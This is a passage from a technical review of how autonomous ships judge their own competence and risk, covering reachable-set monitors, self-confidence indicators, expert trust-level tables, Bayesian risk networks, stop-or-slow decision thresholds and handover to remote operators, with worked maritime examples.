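The pool monitor determined when the tug should turn, but it did not check whether the turn was safe. It predicted the tug's movement by assuming constant speed and heading, and the evasive manoeuvre was a fixed pattern. To judge a planned manoeuvre, the cargo ship would have to use the planned track in its prediction and test the result against a formula for safe passing.

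A full-size ship would also have to look further ahead. For vessels of similar shape, times grow roughly with the square root of length, so a 2.5-second prediction for a one-metre tug corresponds to about 22 seconds for an 80-metre ship. At ten knots the ship covers only 115 metres in that time, so it needs predictions several minutes long. But the reachable sets grow with every second. A ferry at 14 knots travels 1.3 kilometres in three minutes, and if the set includes every turn it could make, most results will be undecided.

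Another difficulty is that the autonomous vessel has no model of the ferry. Dietrich and colleagues could calculate the drillship's tubes because they had a model of it and knew what its thrusters could do. At sea, AIS may give the ferry's length and type, but it doesn't give the thrust the ferry is using. The designers would need tubes for classes of vessel, wide enough to cover the differences within each class.

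In the pool, motion capture also supplied almost exact positions. Radar supplies a track with a covariance, and if that covariance is too small, the reachable set starts too small. Zhang, Chai and colleagues' credibility-aware controller, described earlier, at least enlarges a covariance that is too small before checking for collisions.

### When the waves exceed the observed extremes

The guarantee assumes the disturbances at sea come from the same distribution as those in the simulation. Suppose the cargo ship predicts the ferry's passing range 100 seconds ahead, and the only uncertainty is a steady sideways push on the ferry. In the trials, this push produced an acceleration of at most 0.003 metres per second squared in either direction. Over 100 seconds, that moves the ferry by up to ½ × 0.003 × 100² = 15 metres, so a predicted range of 230 metres becomes 215 to 245 metres, which is the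 clear pass in the earlier table.

The next table shows what happens in rougher water if every push within the true limits is equally likely.

| True limit on the push | True range | Outside the predicted interval | Closer than 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trials | 215 to 245 m | None | None |
| Twice as large | 200 to 260 m | 1 in 2 | None |
| Three times as large | 185 to 275 m | 2 in 3 | 1 in 6 |

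The monitor reports the same interval, clear pass and guarantee in all three cases. When the push doubles, the guarantee is false, although the ferry still keeps its distance. When the push triples, one pass in six breaks the rule and the monitor raises no alarm.

Dietrich and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing the disturbances in their 60 wave trials with the limits they had used. Two trials fell outside the limits, which could happen by chance even if the waves had not become worse. If 100 trials set the limits, a new trial under the same conditions has about a 2 per cent chance of exceeding them in any one direction of motion, such as forwards and backwards. For forward and sideways motion together, two or three trials in 60 should exceed them by chance. The result still shows that the observed extremes are not true limits, even in a pool with controlled waves.

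As they note, a disturbance outside the limits does not necessarily push a vessel out of the tube, because the tube was fitted to the most extreme simulated trajectories. A strong but brief force may move the vessel less than a moderate, sustained one. A more direct test would compare the drillship's measured positions with the predicted tubes.

Mahesh and colleagues estimate disturbances while the vessel is under way rather than relying on fixed limits. Their small uncrewed vessel on the Charles River, near Boston, compared its recent motion with a reference model and used the difference, with its uncertainty, to calculate new reachable sets in real time. The sets adapted in tests that included thruster failures and added drag. The method can respond only after a disturbance has affected the vessel, so it cannot anticipate a sudden gust.

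The cargo ship could combine the two methods. It has access to its own ordered thrust, so it can calculate b continuously and withdraw the guarantee when b leaves the limits. It can't do this for the ferry, but if rough water pushes one vessel beyond its limits, there is good reason to doubt the limits for the other.

### Judging competence at a whole task

A monitor may approve every turn on a voyage that the ship should not have started. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes factorised machine self-confidence, a method that instead estimates how well a system is likely to perform a task, though it was not developed for ships. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) published an earlier version in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* and tested it on a navigation problem for an unmanned vehicle.

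It has five separate indicators:

| Indicator | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the predicted results meet the required standard |
| Solver quality | Whether the planner finds good enough plans |
| Model quality | Whether the system's model matches reality |
| Alignment | Whether the system has understood what the user wants |
| Past experience | How the system has performed on similar tasks |

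For outcome assessment, the system simulates the task many times and records a result z for each run, such as a score or a time saved. A person sets the lowest acceptable result, z*. The system then calculates two averages over all the runs. U is the average amount by which results exceed z*, counting zero for runs that fall short, and L is the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that meet the standard. The indicator is:

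I = (U − L) / (U + L)

The index I ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to +1, when every run exceeds it. Suppose the standard, z*, is 0, half the runs score 25 and half score −5. Then U is 12.5, L is 2.5 and I is 10/15, or about 0.67. I is well above 0 even though the chance of success is only 50 per cent, because the successes exceed the standard by much more than the failures miss it.

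In the worked example, a truck delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck's planner scores 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each time step on the road. With z* at 0, the truck must arrive within ten steps without being caught. In 10,000 simulated runs of one delivery, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than it arrived, and the indicator was negative. The planner was using the best plan for its model, so the indicator was low because the task was hard. On a network with more escape routes, the indicator rose considerably.

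A single number can hide the difference between a slightly close pass and a collision. Suppose the cargo ship used this indicator for its passing distance, with a standard of 200 metres. In one set of simulations, 85 per cent of passes exceed the standard by 10 metres and 15 per cent fall short by 10. In another, 95 per cent exceed it by 60 metres and 5 per cent end in a collision, a shortfall of 200. Both sets give an indicator of 0.70. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* acknowledges that small, likely gains can balance large, rare losses, and suggests separate indicators for different outcomes. A ship would need a separate indicator for collisions.

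Solver quality measures how well the system's planner performs compared with a trusted planner with more computing power or time. A value of 1 means the two perform equally well, near 0 means the system's planner is much worse, and near 2 means it is much better. Running the trusted planner on board may be impractical, so a neural network trained on 341 road networks predicts how well the trusted planner would perform. In tests that ran both planners directly, a planner that searched ten steps ahead scored 1.01 on a network of 13 junctions but 0.43 on one of 45.

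The indicators need to be read together. In one simulation on an easy road network, the planner stopped before finding a good plan, and outcome assessment fell to −1. That score alone would suggest the delivery was impossible. For a ship, a low outcome assessment with good solver quality might be a reason to wait for better weather, while poor solver quality would be a reason to give the planner more time or ask a person for a route.

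There is some evidence that these reports help people. In an experiment with 255 online participants, those who saw both indicators made better decisions about approving or cancelling deliveries than the other groups did. Their trust in the planner rose only slightly, which is reassuring because the deliveries were difficult and the planner often failed.

### Two judgements from one model

The temporal-logic monitor tests a particular manoeuvre against a rule and can repeat the test every second or so, whereas machine self-confidence assesses competence at a task, usually before the task begins. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* treats formal methods such as temporal logic as complementary to its own methods. The cargo ship could use outcome assessment to decide whether to enter the fog, and the monitor to check each turn once it is in the fog.

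But if both use the same model of the ship, their agreement adds little. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) makes trust in a machine's self-assessment depend on how well the measure reflects the fit between the machine's models and the task. Suppose both programs calculate from the ordered thrust that the cargo ship is making ten knots, but the weak port thruster limits it to 9.5. After three minutes the ship is about 46 metres short of its predicted position. If the passing distance shrinks by the same amount, a predicted range of 215 to 245 metres becomes 169 to 199, all of which is too close. The monitor would still report a clear pass, and the simulated voyages behind the outcome assessment would contain the same error.

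The model-quality indicator should catch this, but *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* develops only outcome assessment and solver quality in detail. It proposes testing the model against records of earlier runs, which a ship on its first voyage doesn't have. The cargo ship has more immediate evidence while under way, because its fault diagnosis can already estimate a 20 per cent loss in the port thruster. The software has to pass that estimate to the model that both judgements use, and recalculate any manoeuvre it has already approved.

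## Combining the evidence into one trust level or risk estimate

The cargo ship in the fog now has several results. Its fault diagnosis estimates a 20 per cent loss in the port thruster. The residuals of its position filter look normal, although the position is wrong. The gap between radar and AIS scores 3.6, just under the limit of 3.84, and an image monitor rejects nearly everything from the cameras. None of these results alone settles whether the ship should keep going at ten knots, and the operator ashore may not have time to weigh them all.

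Designers have proposed combining these results into either a trust level, looked up in tables that experts fill in before the voyage, or a risk estimate, calculated from a network of causes and effects.

### Trust levels from an expert table

Searle, a systems engineer, grades trust in a ship from 0 to 4. At level 4, people can expect the ship to make sensible decisions by itself. At level 3, they should watch for parts with reduced trust, and at level 2, the ship can do a limited set of tasks under closer supervision. Level 1 means a high risk that the ship can't cope with its situation. At level 0, its behaviour is unpredictable, and people should try to take control away from the software, though this may fail.

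The levels cover five aspects, which Searle adapted from a British specification for trustworthy software:

- Safety: operating without a risk of unacceptable harm.
- Reliability: operating as requested without developing a fault.
- Availability: performing a task when someone requests it.
- Resilience: continuing to function after a fault, damage or error.
- Security: functioning without outside interference, whether malicious or accidental.

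The assessment starts with subsystems, which are complete items such as a generator or a radar. Before the voyage, experts score each subsystem's design, operating history and maintenance on all five aspects. The lowest of these 15 scores is the highest level the subsystem can have during the voyage. In Searle's example, a mission-planning system scores 4 on everything except two maintenance scores of 3, which reflect maintenance problems, so its level can't rise above 3.

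While the vessel is under way, software monitors each subsystem's signals for the five kinds of anomaly introduced earlier. The signals measure performance (current output), capability (spare capacity, such as the number of working generators) or health (such as vibration). Experts have already decided how much each anomaly reduces trust for each kind of signal. The table shows Searle's example for a propulsion motor's performance signal, with the last column added for comparison.

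| Anomaly | Safety | Reliability | Availability | Resilience | Security | Average | Level | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal lost | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard limit crossed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Soft limit crossed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 |
| More noise | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Drift | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 | 2 |

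The software averages the five scores and rounds down. If the motor crosses a hard limit, its scores of 2, 1, 3, 3 and 4 average 2.6, so it gets level 2, or its cap if that is lower. The level of a function, such as propulsion, is the lowest level among its subsystems, and the ship's level is the lowest among its functions, so a motor at level 2 brings the whole ship down to level 2 if nothing else is wrong.

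### What the average and the minimum hide

In the hard-limit example, the average hides a reliability score of 1, partly because the motor scores 4 for security. Yet whether such a motor will keep turning matters most. A subsystem that scored 0 for safety and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and get level 3, which Searle labels "high trust". He rounds down for caution, but this always lowers the result by less than one level.

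Taking the lowest score would give the motor level 1. However, the minimum does not show how much is wrong, because scores of 1, 4, 4, 4 and 4 give the same level as five 1s. False alarms also accumulate, because Searle uses the minimum from the subsystems upwards, so one low reading lowers the whole ship's level. If a ship has 30 subsystems, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of a falsely low level, the ship's level is too low 79 per cent of the time.

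The minimum also takes no account of alternatives. In fog the cameras might fall to level 1, which would lower the rating for sensing, and then for the whole ship, to 1, even if the designers planned for the ship to continue on radar. Searle addresses this by letting the operator override an anomaly before it enters the calculation, so that equipment the ship doesn't need for its present task has no effect. But if the operator overrides a lidar fault in open water and nobody cancels the override, the display may still show level 4 six hours later when the ship starts docking and needs the lidar most. Each override should therefore expire at the end of the task for which it was made.

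Searle presents these rules as one option among several and leaves weighting the aspects for later work. His paper contains worked examples but no experiment, so it provides no evidence that the levels predict failures or help operators. Its suggested uses are also untested. For example, a ship whose level falls could enlarge the zone it keeps clear around itself and tell nearby ships to stay further away. That would be sensible in open water, but if the cargo ship widened its zone from 50 to 100 metres on each side, the zone would fill the entire 200-metre channel.

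### From hazards to a Bayesian network

Researchers at NTNU instead estimate risk, which covers both the likelihood and the severity of harm. They did much of this work in NTNU's *ORCAS* project, in which the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime and the classification society DNV also took part.

In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues describe a method that starts with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw the ship as a set of controllers that give orders and receive feedback, then work out how each order could cause harm. An order can be missing when needed, harmful in itself, given too early or too late, or kept in force for too long or too short a time.

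Utne and colleagues use the example of an uncrewed ship with a supervisor ashore. The accident is a collision, and the hazard is failing to keep a safe distance from obstacles. One unsafe order is a route update that leads too close to an obstacle, and they describe seven scenarios that could produce it. In one, the ship's estimate of its own position is wrong. In another, the ship mistakes an iceberg for a cargo ship and expects it to give way. Such errors can occur when no component has broken, so a list of component failures could miss them.

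The scenarios then become part of a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each cause or effect is a node with a few possible states, such as high, medium or low. A table for each node gives the probability of its states for every combination of its causes' states. The hazard is at the top, and below it are the unsafe order, the seven scenarios and, at the bottom, 17 input factors such as traffic density, visibility and the reliability of obstacle detection. The software enters the factors it can measure and calculates probabilities for the other nodes.

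The ship's monitors supply some of these inputs. A designer can set the reliability of the position estimate to a fixed value based on equipment quality, or let it vary with live data such as signal noise and the number of outliers. Such quantities can serve as risk indicators, which are measurements that show how a risk is changing. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* (2022) uses a Bayesian network to identify them.

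### One alarm, worked through

A four-node network is enough to show the calculation. The nodes are the radar's condition, an alarm from the program that monitors the radar, the visibility, and whether the ship loses awareness of its surroundings, which here means missing a nearby vessel.

Suppose the radar has a 5 per cent chance of being degraded. The monitor raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time if the radar is degraded and 10 per cent of the time if it is healthy. After an alarm:

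P(degraded | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 = 0.32

In 1,000 such cases, 50 radars would be degraded and 950 would be healthy. The alarm would go off for 45 of the degraded radars and 95 of the healthy ones, so most alarms would be false even though the monitor is right 90 per cent of the time.

The next table shows the resulting risk of losing awareness. The values in the columns for a healthy and a degraded radar are assumed, and the other three columns are calculated from them.

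| Visibility | Radar healthy | Radar degraded | Before the check | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Fog | 1% | 30% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |

In fog, for example, the risk after an alarm is 0.32 × 30% + 0.68 × 1%, or 10.3%, about 15 times the risk after the same alarm in clear weather. Searle's table gives the same level in both conditions, although he suggests that the weights might one day depend on weather and traffic.

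A network can also use evidence too weak to set off an alarm, which a scheme that reacts only to alarms would discard. Without a fault, random error gives the gap between the ferry's radar and AIS a standard deviation of about 32 metres. Suppose a position fault on either ship adds an error with a standard deviation of 60 metres. The ferry's 60-metre gap is then about 1.9 times as likely with a fault as without one. If the chance of a fault was 1 per cent beforehand, it rises to 1.9 per cent.

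The two approaches also differ when a monitor raises no alarm. If a monitor can't detect a slow drift in the satellite position, it is equally likely to raise no alarm with or without one, so the lack of an alarm leaves the probability of a drift unchanged. In Searle's scheme, a subsystem with no detected anomaly keeps its full level unless the experts capped it before the voyage.

### Weighing risk against cost

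*Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), an NTNU doctoral thesis, argues that existing control systems optimise efficiency and cost well but often can't assess safety. A supervisory risk controller adds that assessment by using the network to estimate the risk of each way of operating the ship, and weighs the risk against the cost.

Suppose a collision costs 5 million euros. If the cargo ship loses awareness of its surroundings, the chance of a collision is 5 per cent at ten knots and 1 per cent at five knots. The delay from slowing down costs 10,000 euros. The table adds this cost to the expected loss from collisions.

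| Situation | Stay at 10 knots | Slow to 5 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, before the radar check | €6,100 | €11,200 |
| Fog, after an alarm | €25,800 | €15,200 |
| Clear, after an alarm | €1,800 | €10,400 |

The controller slows the ship only after an alarm in fog. The costs are equal when the risk of losing awareness is 5 per cent.

The choice of machinery involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a ship running on one generator has a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of losing power for ten minutes. Drifting at one knot, it would move about 300 metres, which is harmless offshore but enough to put it aground in the channel. If a grounding costs 5 million euros, the expected loss in the channel is 500 euros an hour. If a second generator costs 100 euros an hour to run and removes nearly all this risk, it is worth using in the channel but not offshore.

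In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022), Johansen and Utne tested a controller that could change the ship's active machinery, control mode and speed. They report that it chose the best combination to keep the ship under safe control as conditions changed along a route. In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (2023), Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues added electronic charts and used temporal logic and Gaussian processes to check the controller against safety and performance requirements. They then compared it with data from a conventional crewed ship on two coastal routes and found similar speed and manoeuvring.

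This suggests that the controller behaves sensibly on such routes. It is weaker evidence that the risk estimates are right, because a controller with poor estimates could still choose ordinary speeds in ordinary conditions. Johansen, Utne and colleagues (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control with Application to Industrial Drone Inspection*, used a related controller to adjust safety-critical settings on a real machine during operation, but the machine was a tethered drone for industrial inspection.

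Utne and colleagues point to a simpler program that some commercial ships already use, the consequence analysis in dynamic positioning systems. It calculates whether a vessel could still hold its position after any single failure in its thrusters or power supply, and warns the crew if it could not. It assumes static conditions and contains no risk model. The researchers propose extending it to failures of navigation sensors. They also suggest simulating the voyage ahead so that the controller can compare future risks as well as present ones.

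Sometimes every option carries a risk. The *AutoNaut*, an uncrewed NTNU vessel, uses waves for propulsion and solar panels for its electronics. When power runs short, it switches off its scientific instruments first and then its module for advanced navigation and collision avoidance. This saves electricity for the fallback autopilot but makes the vessel less aware of its surroundings. On a 19-day mission off Norway in March and April 2021, it lost contact with its operators and ran aground in high waves and strong wind with its batteries low.

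*Dynamic Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Kristensen, Liu and Utne, 2022) models the trade-off between saving energy and maintaining awareness with a dynamic Bayesian network. The model repeats the same network for successive time steps and links them, so weak sunshine today can raise the estimated risk of losing power tomorrow. The paper concludes that the risk changes with time and that balancing energy and awareness is important for safety. The grounding shows why such a model would be useful, but not whether it would have prevented the accident.

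### A risk index along the route

Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, put a Bayesian network inside a route planner. The planner adds random points to a growing tree of possible routes and connects each one by the cheapest acceptable path. At sample points along each connection, the network estimates the probability of five grades of harm from a collision or a grounding. The grades have weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For each hazard, the planner averages the weights by probability and divides by 256, which gives an index between 0 and 1. It then combines the two:

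r = 1 − (1 − r_collision) × (1 − r_grounding)

If the collision index is 0.08 and the grounding index is 0.10, r is 0.172. The planner rejects any connection where r exceeds 0.15 at a sample point, so it rejects this one, although either hazard alone would be acceptable. Among the remaining routes, it minimises a combination of distance, accumulated risk and turning. Checking the highest value prevents a good average from hiding a short dangerous stretch, as one hid the motor's low reliability in Searle's example.

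They simulated a vessel with the dimensions of the 36-metre research ship *Gunnerus* entering the Norwegian harbour of Kristiansund at three metres per second. Each risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds. The planner had to produce a new route within the 16.7 seconds the vessel takes to cover 50 metres, which allows about 88,000 calculations, enough for a tree of roughly 1,640 points. Searle prepared his tables in advance partly to save computing on board, but this result suggests a moderately sized network can run fast enough.

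The planner also ignores the COLREGs, so it may pass a ship on the side the rules forbid. When several ships are nearby, it considers only the one with the smallest predicted passing distance. It assumes that every ship holds its course and speed.

The limit of 0.15 has no clear meaning outside this particular network. If there is only one hazard, a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe, such as loss of life or of the ship, gives an index of exactly 0.15, which the planner accepts. A 60 per cent chance of a critical outcome, such as a hull breach, gives the same index. No operator would accept such odds if they were real. Gezer and colleagues explain that they did not calibrate the network to accident data, so its values can be used to compare places but are not accident frequencies.

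### Numbers that experts supply

Utne and colleagues did not fill in the probabilities in their network, and doing so would be a large job. In their example, the node for predicting another vessel's intentions has six input factors with 972 combinations of states. Two other scenarios feed into the node and raise the total to 8,748. Accident records for autonomous ships can't supply a probability for each combination. Gezer and colleagues set the strengths of the links in their network themselves. They shorten the work with a formula that generates each probability table from one weight per cause and a measure of uncertainty.

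A wrong estimate can change what the ship does. If an expert puts the chance of a degraded radar at 1 per cent instead of 5, an alarm raises it to only 8 per cent. The risk of losing awareness in fog is then 3.4 per cent, below the break-even point, so the ship stays at ten knots. New equipment may have no data to show which figure is right.

Supporters of these networks can reply that the numbers are at least visible, so others can test and replace them, whereas a designer who sets an alarm threshold makes similar judgements without writing them down. Gezer and colleagues add that a better network can replace theirs without changes to the planner, and they suggest a structured survey of experts.

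Rough risk estimates can be good enough for comparisons. If every estimate is ten times too high, the safer of two equally long routes still has the lower estimate. But the size of the estimate matters when the controller weighs risk against fuel or applies a fixed limit.

Utne and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet translated general standards of acceptable risk into limits for a controller. For example, the IMO has proposed a maximum risk of death of 1 in 100,000 per year for passengers and third parties on new ships. Spread evenly over the year, that is about one in a billion per hour. A ship that had to stay below this limit every hour might never enter a harbour, even if its risk over the whole year was acceptable.

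Searle's levels have no probabilities attached, so they avoid false precision, but a controller can't use them to decide whether slowing down is worth 10,000 euros. He compares them to safety integrity levels, an established scale for how reliably an electronic safety system works. Utne and colleagues argue that even safety integrity levels don't meaningfully express acceptable risk during operation.

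### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second radar monitor with the same alarm rates also raises an alarm. If the two monitors err independently, the chance that the radar is degraded rises from 32 to 81 per cent, and the risk of losing awareness in fog rises from 10 to 24 per cent. If both process the same echoes and always agree, the correct figures remain 32 and 10 per cent because the second alarm adds no information.

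Repeated checks create the same problem. Three alarms in a row from one monitor would raise the probability to 97 per cent if their errors were independent, but one patch of rough water could cause all three. Repeating the same low score doesn't change the result if the system takes the minimum.

A Bayesian network can represent the shared cause by including rough water as a node with arrows to each alarm. This works well for the connections that designers know about, but some of these are still difficult to model. Utne and colleagues leave open how to handle factors that appear several times when analysts merge the networks for different unsafe orders. Gezer and colleagues combine the collision and grounding indices as if the hazards were independent, although both depend on some of the same conditions.

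### Hazards that nobody listed

A calculated risk covers only the hazards in the model. None of the 17 input factors in the example by Utne and colleagues describes the operator ashore. The review of decision support by Zhang and colleagues describes a framework with 23 human factors, including experience, training and cooperation. However, the example by Utne and colleagues covers only one unsafe order from one controller, and a complete analysis would presumably include more.

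STPA gives analysts a systematic set of questions, which makes omissions less likely, but it can't prove that the list is complete. Utne and colleagues identified the information the guidance system needs by brainstorming. STPA also provides no way to rank the unsafe orders, so the analysts must decide which ones to study in detail. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) turns the results of a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical optimisation problem, but the optimisation can still include only what the analysts found.

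A designer can add a small probability for causes that nobody listed, which keeps the estimated risk from falling to zero. A fixed value, however, won't reflect signs that something unforeseen is happening. The designer could let the probability rise with unexplained residuals or alarms about unfamiliar conditions, though someone would still have to decide by how much.

### One number for different tasks

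The cargo ship may be fit for one task and unfit for another. A position with a protection level of 20 metres meets the IMO's 25-metre limit for coastal waters but is far above the 0.25-metre limit for automatic docking. The weak port thruster slows the ship by half a knot on a straight course, but could leave it unable to hold its position beside a berth in a strong wind. A single trust level for the whole ship would be too low for the straight course or too high for docking.

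Even for one task, the score depends on how the designer summarises the possible outcomes. Suppose one route has a 1 per cent chance of a critical outcome and another has a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The scale used by Gezer and colleagues gives these outcomes weights of 64 and 256. The averages are 0.64 and 0.51, so the second route looks better. If the designer instead averages only the worst 0.2 per cent of outcomes, the scores are 64 and 256, and the first route looks better. In simulations, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of risk measure influenced the path an autonomous vessel planned.

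Searle defends a single trust level by arguing that an operator can't monitor hundreds of signals and needs something to direct attention. The operator can then check the levels underneath, such as the one for propulsion before a difficult manoeuvre. The planner by Gezer and colleagues similarly stores the probabilities behind each index, so people can see whether the risk of collision or grounding made a route unattractive. A controller also needs a common measure to choose between two speeds.

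These are good reasons to calculate a single number for each option, such as continuing along the channel at five knots or docking now, but not to use one number for the whole ship. Some requirements should also be kept out of the total. If position accuracy were just another term in the total, a large enough saving in fuel or time could outweigh it, and the controller might dock the ship even though its position estimate could be 20 metres off.

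## What the vessel does when its confidence falls

The cargo ship in the fog can respond to falling confidence in five broad ways, and which one helps depends on the fault. Roughly in order of increasing disruption to the voyage, it can widen its safety margins, slow down, switch to another sensor or machine, request help from the operator ashore, or enter a fallback state, a condition of reduced risk that its designers defined in advance.

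### Matching the response to the fault

Widening the margins means keeping further from other ships and from the edges of the channel. This is easy in open water, but here the hull has only 92.5 metres of water on each side.

Slowing down gives the ship more time to react and shortens the distance it needs to stop. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to detect an obstacle and start braking, and then slows by 0.05 metres per second every second. From ten knots it needs about 420 metres to stop, more than the 300 metres its cameras can see. From five knots it needs 143 metres. But a slow ship is easier to push off course. To hold its track in a one-knot cross-current, it has to steer 6 degrees into the current at ten knots and 30 degrees at two.

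Slowing down doesn't help with the satellite fault, because the reported position drifts at the same rate at any speed. The ship needs another source of position, such as radar ranges to charted objects. For the weak port thruster, the ship could command 62.5 kilonewtons to get the 50 it needs, if the thruster has enough reserve and the extra load doesn't worsen the damage.

Asking the operator is fourth on the list, but the vessel often has to ask early because people need time to respond. If the vessel will reach the edge of its operating envelope in five minutes and the operator needs three minutes to respond, it has two minutes to try the other options before asking.

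### When stopping is unsafe

A car can usually stop at the roadside, but a ship that cuts its thrust keeps moving with the wind and current. A cross-current of one knot carries it 31 metres a minute, so the cargo ship would drift from the centreline to the edge of the channel in three minutes. Until then it would obstruct any ship behind it in the fog.

Anchoring prevents drifting, but only if the water is shallow enough, the seabed holds the anchor and the ship has room to swing. In ten metres of water with 50 metres of chain, the stern of the 80-metre cargo ship could swing in a circle about 130 metres in radius. That circle is wider than the channel, and Rule 9 of the COLREGs requires vessels to avoid anchoring in narrow channels if circumstances allow. A ship without a reliable position fix may also drop its anchor on a cable or pipeline.

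Holding position with the thrusters avoids the anchor's problems but depends on working thrusters, enough power and a correct position. With the satellite fault, the controller would keep the reported position fixed by moving the real ship sideways at 0.1 metres a second, and the display would show that the ship had stopped safely. The cargo ship has only stern thrusters, which can't hold it against a side wind if they point straight aft.

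In a narrow channel, the safest fallback is sometimes to keep going slowly until the channel widens. Designers need to provide several fallback states, and the software has to choose among them according to the vessel's location and the fault.

### The point at which to act

Suppose a needless stop costs €10,000. If the ship continues when it should not, there is a 10 per cent chance of a collision costing €5 million, an average loss of €500,000. Continuing wrongly then costs 50 times as much as a needless stop. Let *p* be the chance that continuing is wrong, and measure every cost in needless stops:

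Expected cost of continuing = 50*p*

Cost of stopping = 1

Stopping has the lower expected loss when 50*p* exceeds 1, that is, when *p* exceeds 2 per cent. If only needless stops count as a loss, the earlier rule for keeping or deleting detection boxes applies, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 50), or 1.96 per cent.

The 2 per cent threshold assumes that stopping is safe. If stopping has a chance *q* of causing an equally large loss, the threshold rises to 2 per cent plus *q*. In a channel where *q* is 5 per cent, the ship should stop only when the chance that continuing is wrong exceeds 7 per cent.

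The threshold also changes when the ship has a third option, such as slowing down. Suppose slowing down always adds a loss of 0.2 but reduces the loss caused by a wrong decision from 50 to 10.

| Chance that continuing is wrong | Continue | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | **0.1** | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.5 | **0.3** | 1 |
| 5% | 2.5 | **0.7** | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 1.2 | **1** |

The ship should now slow down at 0.5 per cent and stop at 8 per cent. Being able to slow down lets it act sooner and stop less often.

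The rule's reliability depends on how accurate the estimate of *p* is. The ferry's 60-metre gap between radar and AIS raised the estimated chance of a position fault from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent, just below the 2 per cent threshold. If the designers had started from 1.1 per cent, the same gap would have pushed the estimate over the threshold and stopped the ferry.

### Leaving and resuming normal operation

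Suppose the ship's estimate of *p*, taken once a minute, runs 1.7, 2.2, 1.8, 2.3, 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. With a single threshold at 2 per cent, the ship would change state five times in five minutes. Nearby ships could not tell what it was doing, and the operator would receive repeated alerts about a situation that had hardly changed.

Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming prevent this. If each change of state is half as bad as a needless stop, a ship under way should stop only when 50*p* exceeds 1.5, or *p* exceeds 3 per cent. A stopped ship should resume only when 50*p* + 0.5 is less than 1, or *p* is below 1 per cent. Between 1 and 3 per cent the ship stays in its present state, so none of the six readings causes a change. For safety, a cautious designer might keep the stopping threshold at 2 per cent and lower only the one for resuming, so that the ship is slower to resume but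 no slower to stop.

A low estimate may not be enough to justify resuming. As with a rejected satellite fix, the ship should also have evidence that the original problem is gone.

### The Last Response Engine

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe a working design for such changes of state. Their Last Response Engine is the safety controller of an autonomous underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. It keeps a register of obstacles from the sensor readings, calculates the closest one in every cycle, and sends speed and heading instructions to the autopilot. It has four modes:

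| Mode | What the vehicle does | When it enters the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Operator control | Follows the operator's speed and heading | The operator requests it |
| Main operating | Runs autonomously at full speed | The operator requests it and the safety conditions below hold |
| High caution | Slows to 0.1 metres a second | It comes within a set distance of an obstacle |
| Collision avoidance | Steers away from the obstacle | It detects a collision that may be unavoidable |

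The vehicle can become cautious much more easily than it can start running autonomously. To go from operator control to the main mode, it must be moving at no more than 0.1 metres a second. It must also be more than 7.5 metres from the nearest moving obstacle, more than 0.3 (presumably metres) from the nearest fixed one, and outside the exclusion zones near the wall and the surface. The change to high caution needs no request. One trigger is moving horizontally at 0.1 metres a second or faster within the set distance of a fixed obstacle.

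The published verification is limited. One automated check looks in the design for the right conditions on the changes from the main mode to high caution. Wei and colleagues also give a machine-checked theorem that the controller can't deadlock, that is, reach a state from which it can do nothing further. But their diagram of the safety argument marks this proof as failed. This may be because they deliberately injected an error to show how their tool reports one, but the explanation is unclear from the paper. They leave validation, such as software testing, for later.

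Even a proof that the controller cannot deadlock would not show that the vehicle avoids collisions, since a controller that kept driving into the wall would also be free of deadlock. The safety argument assumes that the sensors and autopilot work. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the register is empty at that spot and the vehicle stays in its main mode at full speed. Slowing to 0.1 metres a second is also safer in a pond than in a tidal channel, where a ship moving that slowly would drift with the current.

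### Handing over to a person

The review of decision support by Zhang and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of remote supervisor. A backup operator follows the navigation data and decides whether to take over. A passive operator waits until the system requests help, and so depends entirely on the system's self-assessment. The drift in the cargo ship's satellite position raises no alarm, so a passive operator would not learn of it, whereas a backup operator might notice the ferry's radar and AIS positions diverging. The review finds that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

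When the ship alerts its operator, it has to report more than the name of a faulty part. Under the IMO's code for autonomous ships, adopted in May 2026, an alert should let the operator understand the consequences and choose an action, and one situation should produce one alert where practicable. For the cargo ship, a useful alert might report that its position could be wrong by 60 metres, that it has slowed to five knots and is taking radar ranges, and that it could reach the edge of the channel in six minutes. The alert should also list what the ship can't observe, such as anything the cameras would normally detect beyond 300 metres.

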